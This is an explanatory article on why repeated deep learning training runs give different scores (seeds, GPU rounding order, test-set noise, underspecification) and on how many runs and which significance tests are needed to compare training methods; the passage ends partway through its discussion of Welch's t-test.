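# Comparing deep learning training methods when results vary between runs: seeds, failed runs, training loss and weight decay

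## Why do two runs of the same training recipe give different results?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable coefficients, called weights. Training is the search for weights that make the function useful, for example at labeling photographs correctly or predicting the next word of a text. Researchers regularly propose new training methods, and they argue for them by training a network the old way and the new way and comparing the scores. But two training runs of the same network with the same method rarely end with the same score. The gap is often a fraction of a percentage point, which can be as large as the improvement the researchers hope to show. Sometimes one of the two networks learns nothing. A fair comparison has to allow for both problems, and it helps to know first what causes them.

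### How training works

Nearly all training uses gradient descent. It needs a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on some set of examples. For a network that sorts images into classes, the usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right class. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight, showing how the loss would change if that weight went up slightly. Training moves every weight a short way downhill. With $w$ for the weights, $g$ for the gradient and $\eta$ for the learning rate, one step is

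$$w \leftarrow w - \eta g$$

and a run repeats it thousands or millions of times. The learning rate sets the length of the step. If it is too small, training crawls; if it is too large, the steps overshoot and the loss can grow instead of shrinking.

Calculating the gradient over the whole dataset at every step would take too much compute, so practitioners estimate it from a small random batch of examples. This random sampling is why the method is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. One pass through the training data is called an epoch.

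The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. SGD with momentum updates the weights using a decaying sum of recent gradients, which smooths out the noise from single batches. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second, so each weight gets its own step size. Many recipes add weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step.

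Researchers split their data into three sets. They compute gradients only on the training set. They use the validation set to make choices, such as which learning rate to use or which checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved at some point in the run) to keep. At the end, they use the test set to estimate how well the chosen network performs on examples that influenced neither the weights nor the choices.

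A run is one complete training, from the starting weights to the end of the schedule. Its configuration is everything the experimenter chooses beforehand except the seed, including the model, data, optimizer, training length, and hyperparameters such as the learning rate. The seed is the number that starts the random number generator. The generator uses a fixed formula, so the same seed produces the same sequence of numbers.

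### Where chance enters

Before the first step, the program draws the initial weights at random. The weights have to differ because identical units in a layer would receive identical gradients and stay identical. At the start of each epoch, the program shuffles the training data, which determines which examples share a batch and the order of the batches. When it loads a batch of images, it may also crop or flip each one at random (data augmentation), so that the network trains on more varied images than the dataset contains. Dropout sets a random part of some layers' outputs to zero at each step, which makes the network less dependent on any single unit.

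Reinforcement learning adds another source of variation. The network controls an agent that learns from rewards for its own actions, and the agent has to try random actions to find out which ones are rewarded. The data it learns from therefore depends on chance, and finding a reward early by luck can change what data it collects afterwards.

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, compared these sources of variation on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained the same network 100 times with only the initial weights varying, 100 times with only the data order varying, and so on for each source and for several combinations. The spread of test accuracy was nearly the same every time, with a standard deviation between 0.21 and 0.26 percentage points, even when all the sources varied together. This is odd because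 independent disturbances normally add up, so we would expect a larger spread when all the sources vary.

The pattern depends on the length of training. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, found it again in full-length runs, but in single-epoch runs, varying any one of three sources of randomness gave 25–40% less variance than varying all three together. Researchers also disagree on how to rank the sources. Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing*, cite one study in which initial weights mattered more than batch order and another that found the opposite.

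### Why fixing the seed is not enough

If the random number generator were the only source of variation, fixing the seed would make two runs identical. Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020) tested this on image classifiers, with the software of the time, in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*. They repeated each configuration 16 times on the same machine, first with the seeds free to vary and then with every seed fixed.

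The study's best-known result is for LeNet5, a small network from the 1990s that classifies handwritten digits. When the seeds varied between runs, the accuracy of its 16 runs ranged from 8.6% to 99.0%. Four runs hardly learned, ending at 8.6%, 9.9%, 10.6% and 19.7% on a task where guessing gives about 10%. Pham and colleagues traced these failures to the random initial weights. When they fixed the seeds, no runs failed and the range shrank to 1.2 percentage points. Seeds made no such difference for larger networks. The table gives the gap between the best and worst of 16 runs, in percentage points, for the software combination where Pham and colleagues found the largest gap.

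| Network | Number of weights | Seeds free | Seeds fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet1 | 7,206 | 10.8 | 0.1 |
| LeNet4 | 69,362 | 10.6 | 0.5 |
| LeNet5 | 107,786 | 90.4 | 1.2 |
| ResNet38 | 565,386 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| ResNet56 | 857,706 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| WRN-28-10 | 36,536,884 | 2.8 | 2.9 |

WRN-28-10, the largest model, scored anywhere from 77.3% to 80.2% even though every run used the same initial weights, data order, augmentation and dropout. The variation came from differences in arithmetic rather than from the random number generator.

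Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which resembles scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. The common 32-bit version, single precision, keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones, and each addition rounds its result to the nearest number that the format can hold. Around 100 million, neighbouring numbers in this format lie 8 apart. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, add up three numbers, $10^8$, $10^{-6}$ and $-10^8$, in two orders:

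$$(10^8 + 10^{-6}) - 10^8 = 0 \qquad\text{but}\qquad (10^8 - 10^8) + 10^{-6} = 10^{-6}$$

On the left, the exact value of the first sum is 100,000,000.000001, which rounds to 100,000,000, so the small number is lost before the subtraction. On the right, the two large numbers cancel first, so the small one is kept. Order can also matter when all the numbers have the same sign. Adding 3 to $10^8$ twice still gives $10^8$, because each 3 is lost in rounding, but adding the two 3s first gives $10^8 + 6$, which rounds up to 100,000,008.

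On a graphics processor (GPU), the usual hardware for training, the order of additions can change from run to run. The chip splits a long sum among many groups of threads that work in parallel. In the fastest method, each group adds its partial sum to a shared total as soon as it finishes, and the order in which groups finish is not controlled. Qiang and colleagues describe this for the gradient computation of attention, the operation that relates the words of a text to one another in a language model. Experiments in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* (2025) showed that the order changed with other jobs on the same chip and with limits on its power supply. Pham and colleagues list two further causes. Libraries may time several algorithms for one operation and keep the fastest, which can differ between runs. Parallel data loaders can also deliver examples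 in a different order even when the shuffle is the same.

These errors are tiny. In one test by Summers and Dinneen, a single operation differed by 0.003% between repetitions. To see how such small differences affect training, they trained a network twice, changing only one weight in the first layer, by the smallest step that single precision allows (on the order of $5\cdot10^{-10}$). The two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 points after one epoch, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. Both networks ended at about 90% accuracy, but with visibly different losses. When they repeated the experiment many times, changing a different weight in each run, the final accuracies varied about as much as under any ordinary source of randomness.

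This explains the odd result about the sources of randomness. Any disturbance, large or small, only has to push the run slightly off its path, and the instability of training then amplifies the difference. The sensitivity also lasts beyond the early phase of training. Runs that were identical for the first 50 of 500 epochs still varied nearly as much as runs that differed from the start. However, the sensitivity seems to require depth. In a single-layer network, the nudged run stayed close to the original throughout training.

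*Randomness in Neural Network Training* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) isolated the rounding effect in another way. The researchers used TPUs, Google's training chips, which execute operations in a fixed order, and put all 50,000 training images into one batch. Shuffling the images then only reorders the terms of the gradient sum, which mathematically leaves the gradient unchanged. The trained networks still disagreed on some predictions.

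Lower numerical precision makes these differences larger. When Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, split a language model across 4 GPUs instead of 2 and kept everything else the same, 18 times as many of its next-word predictions changed in a 4-bit number format as in the more usual 16-bit format. In *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026), an experiment with language models whose weights take only two values, the loss differed between seeded reruns by up to about 0.02 nats (the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms), and rounding could determine whether certain runs stalled.

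### What exact repetition takes

Rounding noise can't be controlled with a seed, so an experimenter can only remove it, by restricting the software to slower operations that add numbers in a fixed order. Zhuang and colleagues found that deterministic training took from 101% of the normal GPU time, for a network built for mobile phones, to 746%, for a small network with large image filters on an older GPU. For attention, Qiang and colleagues found that determinism reduced the throughput of the gradient computation by up to 37.9%, and they recovered part of that loss by rescheduling the work. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese language model, describes deterministic operations for the whole of training with minimal overhead.

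Companies accept this drawback mainly to make debugging easier. A hardware fault or a programming error can corrupt a run that lasts for weeks, and Zhou, Zhao and colleagues observe in *OpGuard* that loss curves are too noisy to show where the trouble began. When two runs should match bit for bit, engineers can locate the fault by finding the first place where they differ.

Determinism of this kind usually holds only within one installation. PyTorch, a widely used training library, has a deterministic mode that is guaranteed only for one release on one platform, as *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes. Even the random numbers can differ between machines. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, point out that an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU draw three different sequences from the same seed. They therefore computed each random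 number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence, and forced every machine to add numbers in the same order. They trained a language model on 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in this way, and anyone can replay any step of the run on different hardware and get the same bits. Training ran 5 to 7 times slower than with standard software. Rhyner and colleagues got identical results from AMD and NVIDIA chips, though they compared the two makes over only 200 steps. On larger inputs, each step took 12–60% longer than in the inexact version of the same 4-bit training.

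### Three aims that share one name

Zhuang and colleagues remark that standards of reproducibility differ widely. Three senses of the word matter for comparing training methods: repeating a run exactly, bit for bit; getting the same average from new seeds; and reaching the same conclusion in a new setting, with other data, another network or a better-tuned competing method.

Repeating a run exactly does not reveal a recipe's average result, because it gives the same result every time. Suppose a team had fixed the seed behind LeNet5's 8.6% run and made the software deterministic. Everyone who ran the code would get 8.6% and reasonably conclude that the network cannot read digits, although 12 of the 16 runs did better than any of the four failures. Exact repetition can also preserve a wrong ranking. Over 16 fixed-seed runs each, Pham and colleagues found that ResNet56 averaged 91.2% and ResNet38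 90.3%. But the worst ResNet56 run scored 90.4% and the best ResNet38 run 91.4%, so an unlucky pair of single runs would have put the weaker network a point ahead. *Learning to be Reproducible* (Ahmed, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) calls seed fixing a narrow form of reproducibility because the result stays just as sensitive to the choice of seed.

Mean accuracy can also stay stable when no run exactly repeats another. Zhuang and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, under three conditions: with all the noise present, with only the seeds varying, and with only the rounding varying. Mean accuracies were 76.58%, 76.61% and 76.60%, but within each of the last two conditions, pairs of networks disagreed on nearly 15% of the test images.

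Reinforcement learning for language models is an exception, because rounding may shift the average result itself. This kind of training often uses one program to generate answers and another to compute the updates. If the two round differently, the updates are based on slightly wrong probabilities. In a demonstration by vLLM (2025), an open-source project for running language models, a small model earned less reward when the two programs used different numerical routines than when their results matched bit for bit.

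A stable average across runs doesn't show that the conclusion will hold under other conditions. Yuan and Zobel (2025), in *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, cite a study of three-dimensional medical imaging in which many of the gains reported for new network designs did not appear against strong baselines and under strict validation. New seeds would not have revealed this problem. If the older method uses a badly chosen learning rate in every run, the new method's advantage will reappear with each seed, even though it comes from that learning rate.

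## How large is the variation between seeds, and what does it mean?

To judge a claimed gain, a researcher has to know how much the score varies when only the seed changes. The most thorough measurements come from small image classifiers, because a single GPU can train thousands of them. Language models take far more compute to train, so there is less evidence about them, and researchers can easily confuse the effect of the seed with noise from the test.

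### Thousands of seeds on small images

In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds for 30 seconds each and, in a second experiment, with 500 seeds for twice as long. To see whether a larger dataset would reduce the spread, Picard also fine-tuned (continued training) three pretrained networks on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Only the last layer started from random weights in these runs, so less varied with the seed. The table gives accuracy in percent.

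| Training | Seeds | Mean | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, short | 10,000 | 90.02 | 0.23 | 89.01 | 90.83 |
| CIFAR-10, long | 500 | 90.70 | 0.20 | 90.14 | 91.41 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 pretrained with labels | 50 | 75.48 | 0.10 | 75.25 | 75.69 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 pretrained without labels | 50 | 75.15 | 0.08 | 74.98 | 75.35 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer pretrained without labels | 50 | 76.83 | 0.11 | 76.63 | 77.09 |

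The best and worst of the 10,000 seeds are 1.82 points apart, and Picard remarks that a difference of that size can be an argument for publication at selective conferences. But this gap depends on how many seeds one tries. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected gap on CIFAR-10 is about 7.7 standard deviations (1.8 points) for 10,000 seeds and 6.1 (1.2 points) for 500. For 50 seeds on ImageNet, it is about 4.5 standard deviations, or 0.4 to 0.5 points. The ranges in the table are very close to these values, so the extreme seeds are about as extreme as one would expect. The standard deviation is the better summary because it does not grow with the number of runs.

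A comparison can be misleading even without an extreme seed. In the long CIFAR-10 runs, scores around 90.5% were about as common as scores around 91.0%, so two typical runs of the same configuration can easily differ by half a percentage point.

Accuracy stopped rising after about 25 epochs, and the gap between the best and worst runs stayed the same with further training. Picard inferred that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. This doesn't follow, because all the networks were tested on the same images, and a network can do well on those images without being better in general.

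### Is a lucky seed a better network?

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan tested whether runs with higher accuracy are better or just lucky. He trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 60,000 seeds at each of several training lengths. In the full-length runs of 64 epochs, average accuracy was 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, and a few seeds passed 95%.

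The argument starts with a split of the 10,000 test images into two halves. If some seeds produce better networks, the seeds that do well on one half should also do well on the other. They did in short runs, but hardly at all in the 64-epoch runs, where the top quarter of seeds on one half scored only 0.02 points above average on the other. The best seed on the first half was not above average on the second.

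Jordan then asked whether the same holds for individual images. For each image, he measured the fraction of networks that got it wrong. If errors are independent, a network's score is like the total from 10,000 coin flips, each with its own bias, and knowing that a network missed one image doesn't help predict whether it missed another. In one pair of images he checked, 36.2% of the 60,000 networks classified the first correctly and 60.7% the second. If errors were independent, 21.97% would get both right (0.362 × 0.607), and 21.83% did.

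With $\varepsilon_i$ for the fraction of networks that get image $i$ wrong and $n$ for the number of images, independent errors would give a variance in test accuracy of

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

The variation comes only from images that some networks get right and others get wrong, because the rest add nothing to this sum. For the 64-epoch runs, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149.

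The small remainder is what the networks' real differences in quality can account for. Jordan proved that subtracting the coin-flip variance from the measured variance, and multiplying by $n/(n-1)$, gives an unbiased estimate of how much true accuracy varies between runs. True accuracy here means accuracy over the whole population of images from which the test set came. With the rounded figures above,

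$$\sqrt{0.149^2-0.145^2}\approx 0.034$$

and the exact data gave 0.033 points. A similar calculation for ImageNet gave 0.034. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of true accuracy is therefore about 4.5 times smaller than that of test accuracy. Expressed as a variance, which is the square, it is 20 times smaller.

Jordan also explains why the coin flips can't be avoided. Networks trained with different seeds tend to be calibrated as a group: among the images that 30–40% of them call a cat, about 30–40% are cats. If a fraction $q$ of the networks choose the first class for an image in a two-class task, calibration means that this class is right with probability $q$. The expected error rate on such images is $2q(1-q)$, and the variance of each coin flip is $q(1-q)$, exactly half the error rate. Summed over a test set of $n$ images, this makes the variance of test accuracy roughly the error rate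 divided by $2n$. With 5% errors, the standard deviation is 0.16 points for 10,000 test images and 0.5 points for 1,000. The formula fitted very closely on 511 two-class tasks that Jordan made by regrouping the CIFAR-10 classes. For more than two classes, he proved only a lower limit.

Retraining until a high score appears therefore does not produce a better network, at least in standard image training. A gain smaller than the spread in test scores can still be real. An average improvement of 0.1 points would be three times the variation in true accuracy, but it would be hard to detect with one run per method, because two runs of an unchanged configuration typically differ by about 0.2 points on the test set. Averaging over seeds reduces this noise, as does a larger test set, which needs no extra training.

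Networks trained for only 4 epochs really did differ in quality, with a standard deviation of 0.56 points on the test set and 0.52 in true accuracy. Too high a learning rate also causes real differences. Doubling the learning rate from its best value of 0.5 raised the standard deviation on the test set only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated variance of true accuracy rose fivefold. Jordan conjectures that the best learning rate is generally the largest one that does not cause such real variation.

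The largest exception came from fine-tuning BERT, a 2018 language model, to recognize paraphrases. Across 1,000 runs, the smaller version behaved much like the image classifiers, with a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set and 0.21 in true accuracy. Across 1,000 runs of the larger version, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so a lucky seed did give a better model. A researcher therefore cannot assume that variation between seeds is only test-set luck, and has to check whether seeds that score well on one set of test data also score well on a separate one.

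### Data, initial weights and tuning

Jordan kept the data fixed. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) studied how much the score also depends on which data researchers happen to have and how they happen to choose the hyperparameters. Their five tasks were image classification on CIFAR-10, outlining objects in photographs, two text classification tasks with BERT, and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule.

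For each source of randomness within training, they ran 200 trainings that varied only that source. To vary the data, they drew a new training set from the old one at random with replacement, so some examples appeared several times and others not at all. They then tested on examples left out of the new set. For hyperparameters, they repeated the whole search 20 times with each of three search methods, allowing up to 200 trials per search.

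Data sampling caused the most variation. Initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance, about the same as the order of the training examples. Hyperparameter choice contributed about as much as initial weights on average. These shares do not add up to the total, because the sources interact. The combined variation was about as large as the typical improvement from one published record to the next.

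Most of the data-sampling effect comes from the finite size of the test set. For a classifier with error rate $\tau$ tested on $n$ freshly drawn items, a simple model gives a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\tau(1-\tau)/n}$, which matched the measurements reasonably well. For 5% errors and 10,000 items, this is 0.22 points. That is more than the 0.16 from Jordan's formula, which is for a fixed test set, because the number of hard items also varies between fresh test sets.

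These results suggest that each score should ideally come from new data, new seeds and new hyperparameters found by a complete new search. With $k$ scores and $T$ trials per search, this takes about $k\times T$ trainings. Bouthillier and colleagues needed 1,070 hours of computing for 100 such scores. Searching once and reusing the hyperparameters takes about $k+T$ trainings, which reduced their computing time 51-fold, to 21 hours.

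The cheaper method has a flaw, because runs that share something also share its luck. If the hyperparameters happen to suit one method unusually well, all 100 runs benefit, and averaging cannot remove the error. With $V$ for the variance of a single score and $\rho$ for the average correlation between scores, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{V}{k}+\frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho V$$

The first term shrinks as $k$ grows, but the second approaches $\rho V$. With a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand runs do no better than two uncorrelated runs with the same variance.

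Varying more sources lowers the correlation between runs, which makes the method that needs less compute usable. When Bouthillier and colleagues varied only the initial weights, the average of 100 runs was as accurate as the average of at most 2 ideal runs, on the task where this worked best. Varying only the data made 100 runs equivalent to between 2 and 10 ideal ones, depending on the task, and varying everything except the hyperparameters raised this to between 2 and 100. All three versions used the same amount of compute. The added randomness makes the average more accurate because a fixed source still affects the results. Every run gets the same arbitrary value of that source, so the experimenter never sees what another value would have done.

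### Language models

Pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, is too expensive for most groups to repeat many times. To find a cheaper substitute for repeated runs, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, pretrained ten 1-billion-weight models that differed only in their initial weights and ten that differed only in the order of the training documents.

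Their "seed noise" covers only the initial weights, which is narrower than the usual meaning of seed. To calculate it, they average each model's benchmark score over its last $n$ checkpoints and take the standard deviation of these averages across models. They calculate data-order noise the same way, using the models trained on reordered documents. Checkpoint noise is the standard deviation of a single model's scores at its last $n$ checkpoints. It can be considerable, with accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, spanning 1.7 points over the final 30 checkpoints of 1-billion-weight models.

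Heineman and colleagues compared these measures across benchmarks, after dividing each by the average score. Checkpoint noise accounted for 82% of the differences between benchmarks in seed noise and 86% of those in data-order noise. So a benchmark whose score fluctuates a lot late in one run will probably also vary a lot between runs. This helps with choosing benchmarks, but a team that needs the actual spread between seeds still has to train more than once, because strongly correlated quantities can differ in size.

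They also found that the amount of noise is of little use unless it is compared with the differences one hopes to detect. Using small models trained on 25 different collections of text, they tested whether the ranking of the collections would stay the same for models with 1 billion weights. Neither a benchmark's noise nor the spread of scores among the 25 models predicted this well. The ratio of spread to noise was a much better predictor, explaining 63% of the variation between benchmarks.

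van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, varied initial weights and data order together. They assembled 50 pretraining runs, ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights, all with the same hyperparameters and the same source of training text. For a given size, accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds. The exceptions were two of the ten largest models, whose scores fell more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. These were also the only runs with loss spikes, sudden jumps in training loss. With ten seeds, an observer can recognize such runs as outliers. With one, the outlier might have been the reported result.

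Models trained with different seeds gave different answers even when their accuracy was similar. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Between seeds, kappa peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then settled near 0.5. This fits Jordan's finding that image networks with nearly equal accuracy fail on different items. The disagreement also depends on the type of question. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) measured variation item by item in the 410-million-weight models and found that it was higher on three benchmarks whose questions are designed to be hard for language models (HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC-Challenge).

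These models are small by current standards. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a set of ten runs of a larger model, with 7 billion weights, but the checkpoints are not public. Researchers have published few measurements of how much the largest models' results depend on the seed.

### Training variance and evaluation noise

A language model usually samples each token at random from the probabilities it has calculated, so it can give different answers to the same question with the same weights. Results that differ "between seeds" may come from this sampling, from new training runs, or from both.

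In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured how much scores vary when the trained model stays the same and only its answers change. They ran nine models 20 times each on the same mathematics tests. On AIME 2024, which has 30 questions worth 3.3 points each, scores spread by up to 15 points, or four to five questions. They describe spreads of 5 to 15 points as standard deviations, but with 30 independent questions a standard deviation cannot exceed about 9, so the larger figures make more sense as ranges. One small model's average also differed by up to 8 points between five computing clusters.

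Several research groups trained the same model further with reinforcement learning and reported gains. When Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the results under uniform conditions, the gains were no larger than the variation between repeated evaluations of the starting model. For tests of 30 questions, they recommend averaging at least 10 evaluations. Averaging makes the score on those 30 questions more stable, but it doesn't show how the model would do on 30 others, or whether a second training run would have produced an equally good model.

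In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned an Alibaba model to reason in Greek. They removed randomness from its answers by having it always choose the most probable next token. Three training runs that differed only in the seed scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The 7.7-point gap between the highest and lowest scores is roughly twice the ±3.4 points of uncertainty they calculated from the choice of 1,000 test questions. It was also larger than every effect of data or recipe they had been interpreting, and it overturned five conclusions they had written down.

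Three runs give only a rough estimate of how much scores vary between seeds. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, but its 95% confidence interval is 2.3 to 27.7, and that calculation assumes the scores are normally distributed. Two scores were similar and the third was much lower, which looks more like an occasional failure than normally distributed variation. The low run scored 35.6% on logic questions, compared with about 55% for the other two, and the model omitted the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3%.

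Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *VANTAGE-Bench*. They tested 17 models on footage from fixed cameras in places such as warehouses and roads, and argue that the choice of test items is the main source of uncertainty. When they repeated the evaluation of one model with three seeds, the standard deviation was below 0.5 points on each of the five tasks they checked. To estimate the effect of the items, they resampled the test items with replacement 10,000 times and calculated the score each time. The typical 95% margin was ±1.0 points on a task with 3,276 items and ±7.5 points on a task with 163.

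The two studies disagree less than it appears, because Bhat and colleagues never retrained anything. Their seeds could affect only how a finished model answered, and this model always chose its most probable answer. It helps to write a test score as a sum:

$$\text{score}=\mu+r+q+m+a$$

Here $\mu$ is the method's average accuracy over all seeds and all questions of the same kind. The difference between this run's true accuracy and that average is $r$, and $q$ is the effect of drawing an easy or hard set of questions. The term $m$ is how well this network happens to suit these particular questions, which is what Jordan's coin flips describe, and $a$ is the effect of chance in sampling the answers.

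Someone choosing between two finished models wants to know $\mu+r$ for each, because any benefit from a lucky training run stays with the model. Only $q$, $m$ and $a$ are noise in that comparison, and nearly all of it comes from the items when the answers are not random. Someone comparing two training methods wants to know $\mu$, so $r$ is noise as well, and only new training runs can reduce it, not more questions or repeated evaluations.

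How much $r$ matters depends on the kind of training. For Jordan's fully trained image classifiers, $r$ was tiny, and most of the observed variation between seeds was $m$, which a larger test set would shrink. In the Greek experiment, the score on logic questions dropped by about 20 points in the same run that so often omitted the answer line, which is hard to explain as bad luck on individual questions. A larger test set would have measured that drop more precisely but would not have removed it.

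### Equal scores, different behaviour

Even if two runs are truly equally accurate on data like the test data, they may differ on other data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that score equally well on held-out data. The procedure doesn't favor any of these models, so arbitrary details such as the seed determine which one it returns. The models may solve the task in different ways, and the differences appear when conditions change.

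They distinguish underspecification from a better-known problem, in which the wrong solution fits the training data better than the right one. For example, one skin cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Retraining it would produce the same fault, because the marks do help predict the labels in those data. With underspecification, the fault varies from run to run.

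D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in choices, such as the seed, that left the ordinary test score unchanged. They then ran stress tests, which compared accuracy between groups of examples, used data that differed from the training data in a known way, or changed one feature of an input to see whether the output changed when it should not. In every application they studied, including medical imaging, language processing and predictions from patient records, models that were equivalent on the ordinary test differed on stress tests.

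In Jordan's ImageNet experiment, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy over 1,000 runs was 0.034 points for ordinary ImageNet pictures. It was 0.257 points, more than seven times as large, for ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same kinds of objects. With that much variation, about one pair of networks in every 50 runs would differ by more than a point on the drawings. Jordan could not explain why the variation increases when the data change.

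Studies of language models often measure behaviour other than accuracy. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports five fine-tuning runs for each combination of model and dataset, scored on how often the model gave harmful responses. In the most extreme case, a model with about 1 billion weights scored 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. This result doesn't show that the five models would have been equally accurate. Such measurements are uncommon, which *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of cognitive biases that used three seeds, attributes to the cost of fine-tuning large models.

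Some apparent differences in behaviour are evaluation noise. Van der Wal and colleagues saw large variation between seeds on tests of gender bias, but they suspect that the tests are unreliable, partly because they contain few items, and that the models' biases differ less than the scores. Behaviour can also vary less than accuracy. In the Greek experiment by Kirouane and Petrocheilos, all three models reasoned in Greek practically all the time, and their typical reasoning was 132, 148 and 152 words long, while accuracy varied by 7.7 points. But how often the models ended with the requested answer line varied far more than overall accuracy did.

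## How many runs does it take to show that one method is better?

Suppose a new training method scores two points higher than the old one, averaged over a few runs of each. The gap could come from the method or from the seeds. More runs help to tell which, and the number needed depends mainly on how large the gain is compared with the spread between seeds.

### A formula for the number of runs

The standard deviation, $\sigma$, measures how far single runs typically fall from the method's average. A researcher estimates it from $n$ runs with scores $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and average $\bar x$:

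$$s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar x)^2}$$

Averaging cancels some of the random variation between runs. If single runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average of $n$ independent runs has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, called the standard error, so four times as many runs halve it. When two methods are compared, the variances of their averages add. If both methods have $n$ runs and the same $\sigma$, the standard error of the difference between their averages is $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$.

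A researcher can report a difference between methods that perform equally (a false positive) or miss a real one (a false negative). By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of a false positive. If the methods are equal and their averages follow a bell curve, the gap between the averages is within 1.96 standard errors of zero in 95% of experiments, so researchers claim a difference only when the gap is larger than that.

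The probability of detecting a real gain is the power of the experiment, and a common target is 80%. Since 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre, the true gain $\Delta$ has to be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold:

$$\Delta=(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$$

Solving for $n$, with $z_\alpha=1.96$ and $z_\beta=0.84$, gives the number of runs per method:

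$$n=\frac{2\sigma^2(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

For a spread of 5 points and a gain of 2 points, the number of runs needed is $2\times25\times7.85/4$, or about 98 for each method. With the same spread, a gain of 3 points would take 44 runs of each method, and a gain of 5 points would take 16. The number of runs is proportional to the square of $\sigma/\Delta$, so a gain half as large takes four times as many.

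A spread of 5 points is realistic, since it was 4.4 in Kirouane and Petrocheilos's Greek fine-tuning experiment. But few researchers run a method 98 times. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) note in *How Many Random Seeds?* that every reinforcement learning paper in one well-known review used five seeds or fewer. With five runs per method, a spread of 5 and a true gain of 2, the power is only about 9%. The observed gap would typically have to exceed 7 points to be significant, so the few experiments that found a significant difference would show a gap more than three times the true gain.

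### When the spread is small, or unknown

If the spread is 0.5 points instead of 5, the formula gives 0.98, which rounds up to one run per method. In practice one run is too few, because the formula assumes that the researcher already knows $\sigma$, which can't be estimated from a single run.

An estimate of $\sigma$ from two or three runs may be far too low by chance. The usual correction replaces the bell curve with Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails. Its width depends on the degrees of freedom, the number of independent pieces of information about the spread, which is $2(n-1)$ when two methods have $n$ runs each and equal spread. The threshold of 1.96 standard errors rises to 4.30 for two runs per method, 2.78 for three and 2.31 for five. For a gain of 2 points and a spread of 0.5, power is then about 56% with two runs per method and about 95% with three, so the comparison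 realistically needs three runs per method, not one. In the first example, the correction only raises the number of runs from 98 to about 100.

An estimate of $\sigma$ from a small pilot experiment can be too imprecise for planning how many runs the real experiment needs. The standard deviation of 4.4 in the Greek experiment came from three runs, and its 95% confidence interval was 2.3 to 27.7. For a gain of 2 points, the formula gives 76 runs per method if $\sigma$ is 4.4, 21 if it is 2.3, and about 3,000 if it is 27.7.

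### How identical runs can look different

The formula helps with planning an experiment. To judge one that is finished, Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's t-test, which, unlike the ordinary t-test, does not assume that both methods have the same spread. It divides the observed gap by its standard error:

$$t=\frac{\bar x_1-\bar x_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1+s_2^2/n_2}}$$

The degrees of freedom, which determine how large $t$ must be, come from the same quantities:

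$$\nu\approx\frac{\left(s_1^2/n_1+s_2^2/n_2\right)^2}{\dfrac{s_1^4}{n_1^2(n_1-1)}+\dfrac{s_2^4}{n_2^2(n_2-1)}}$$

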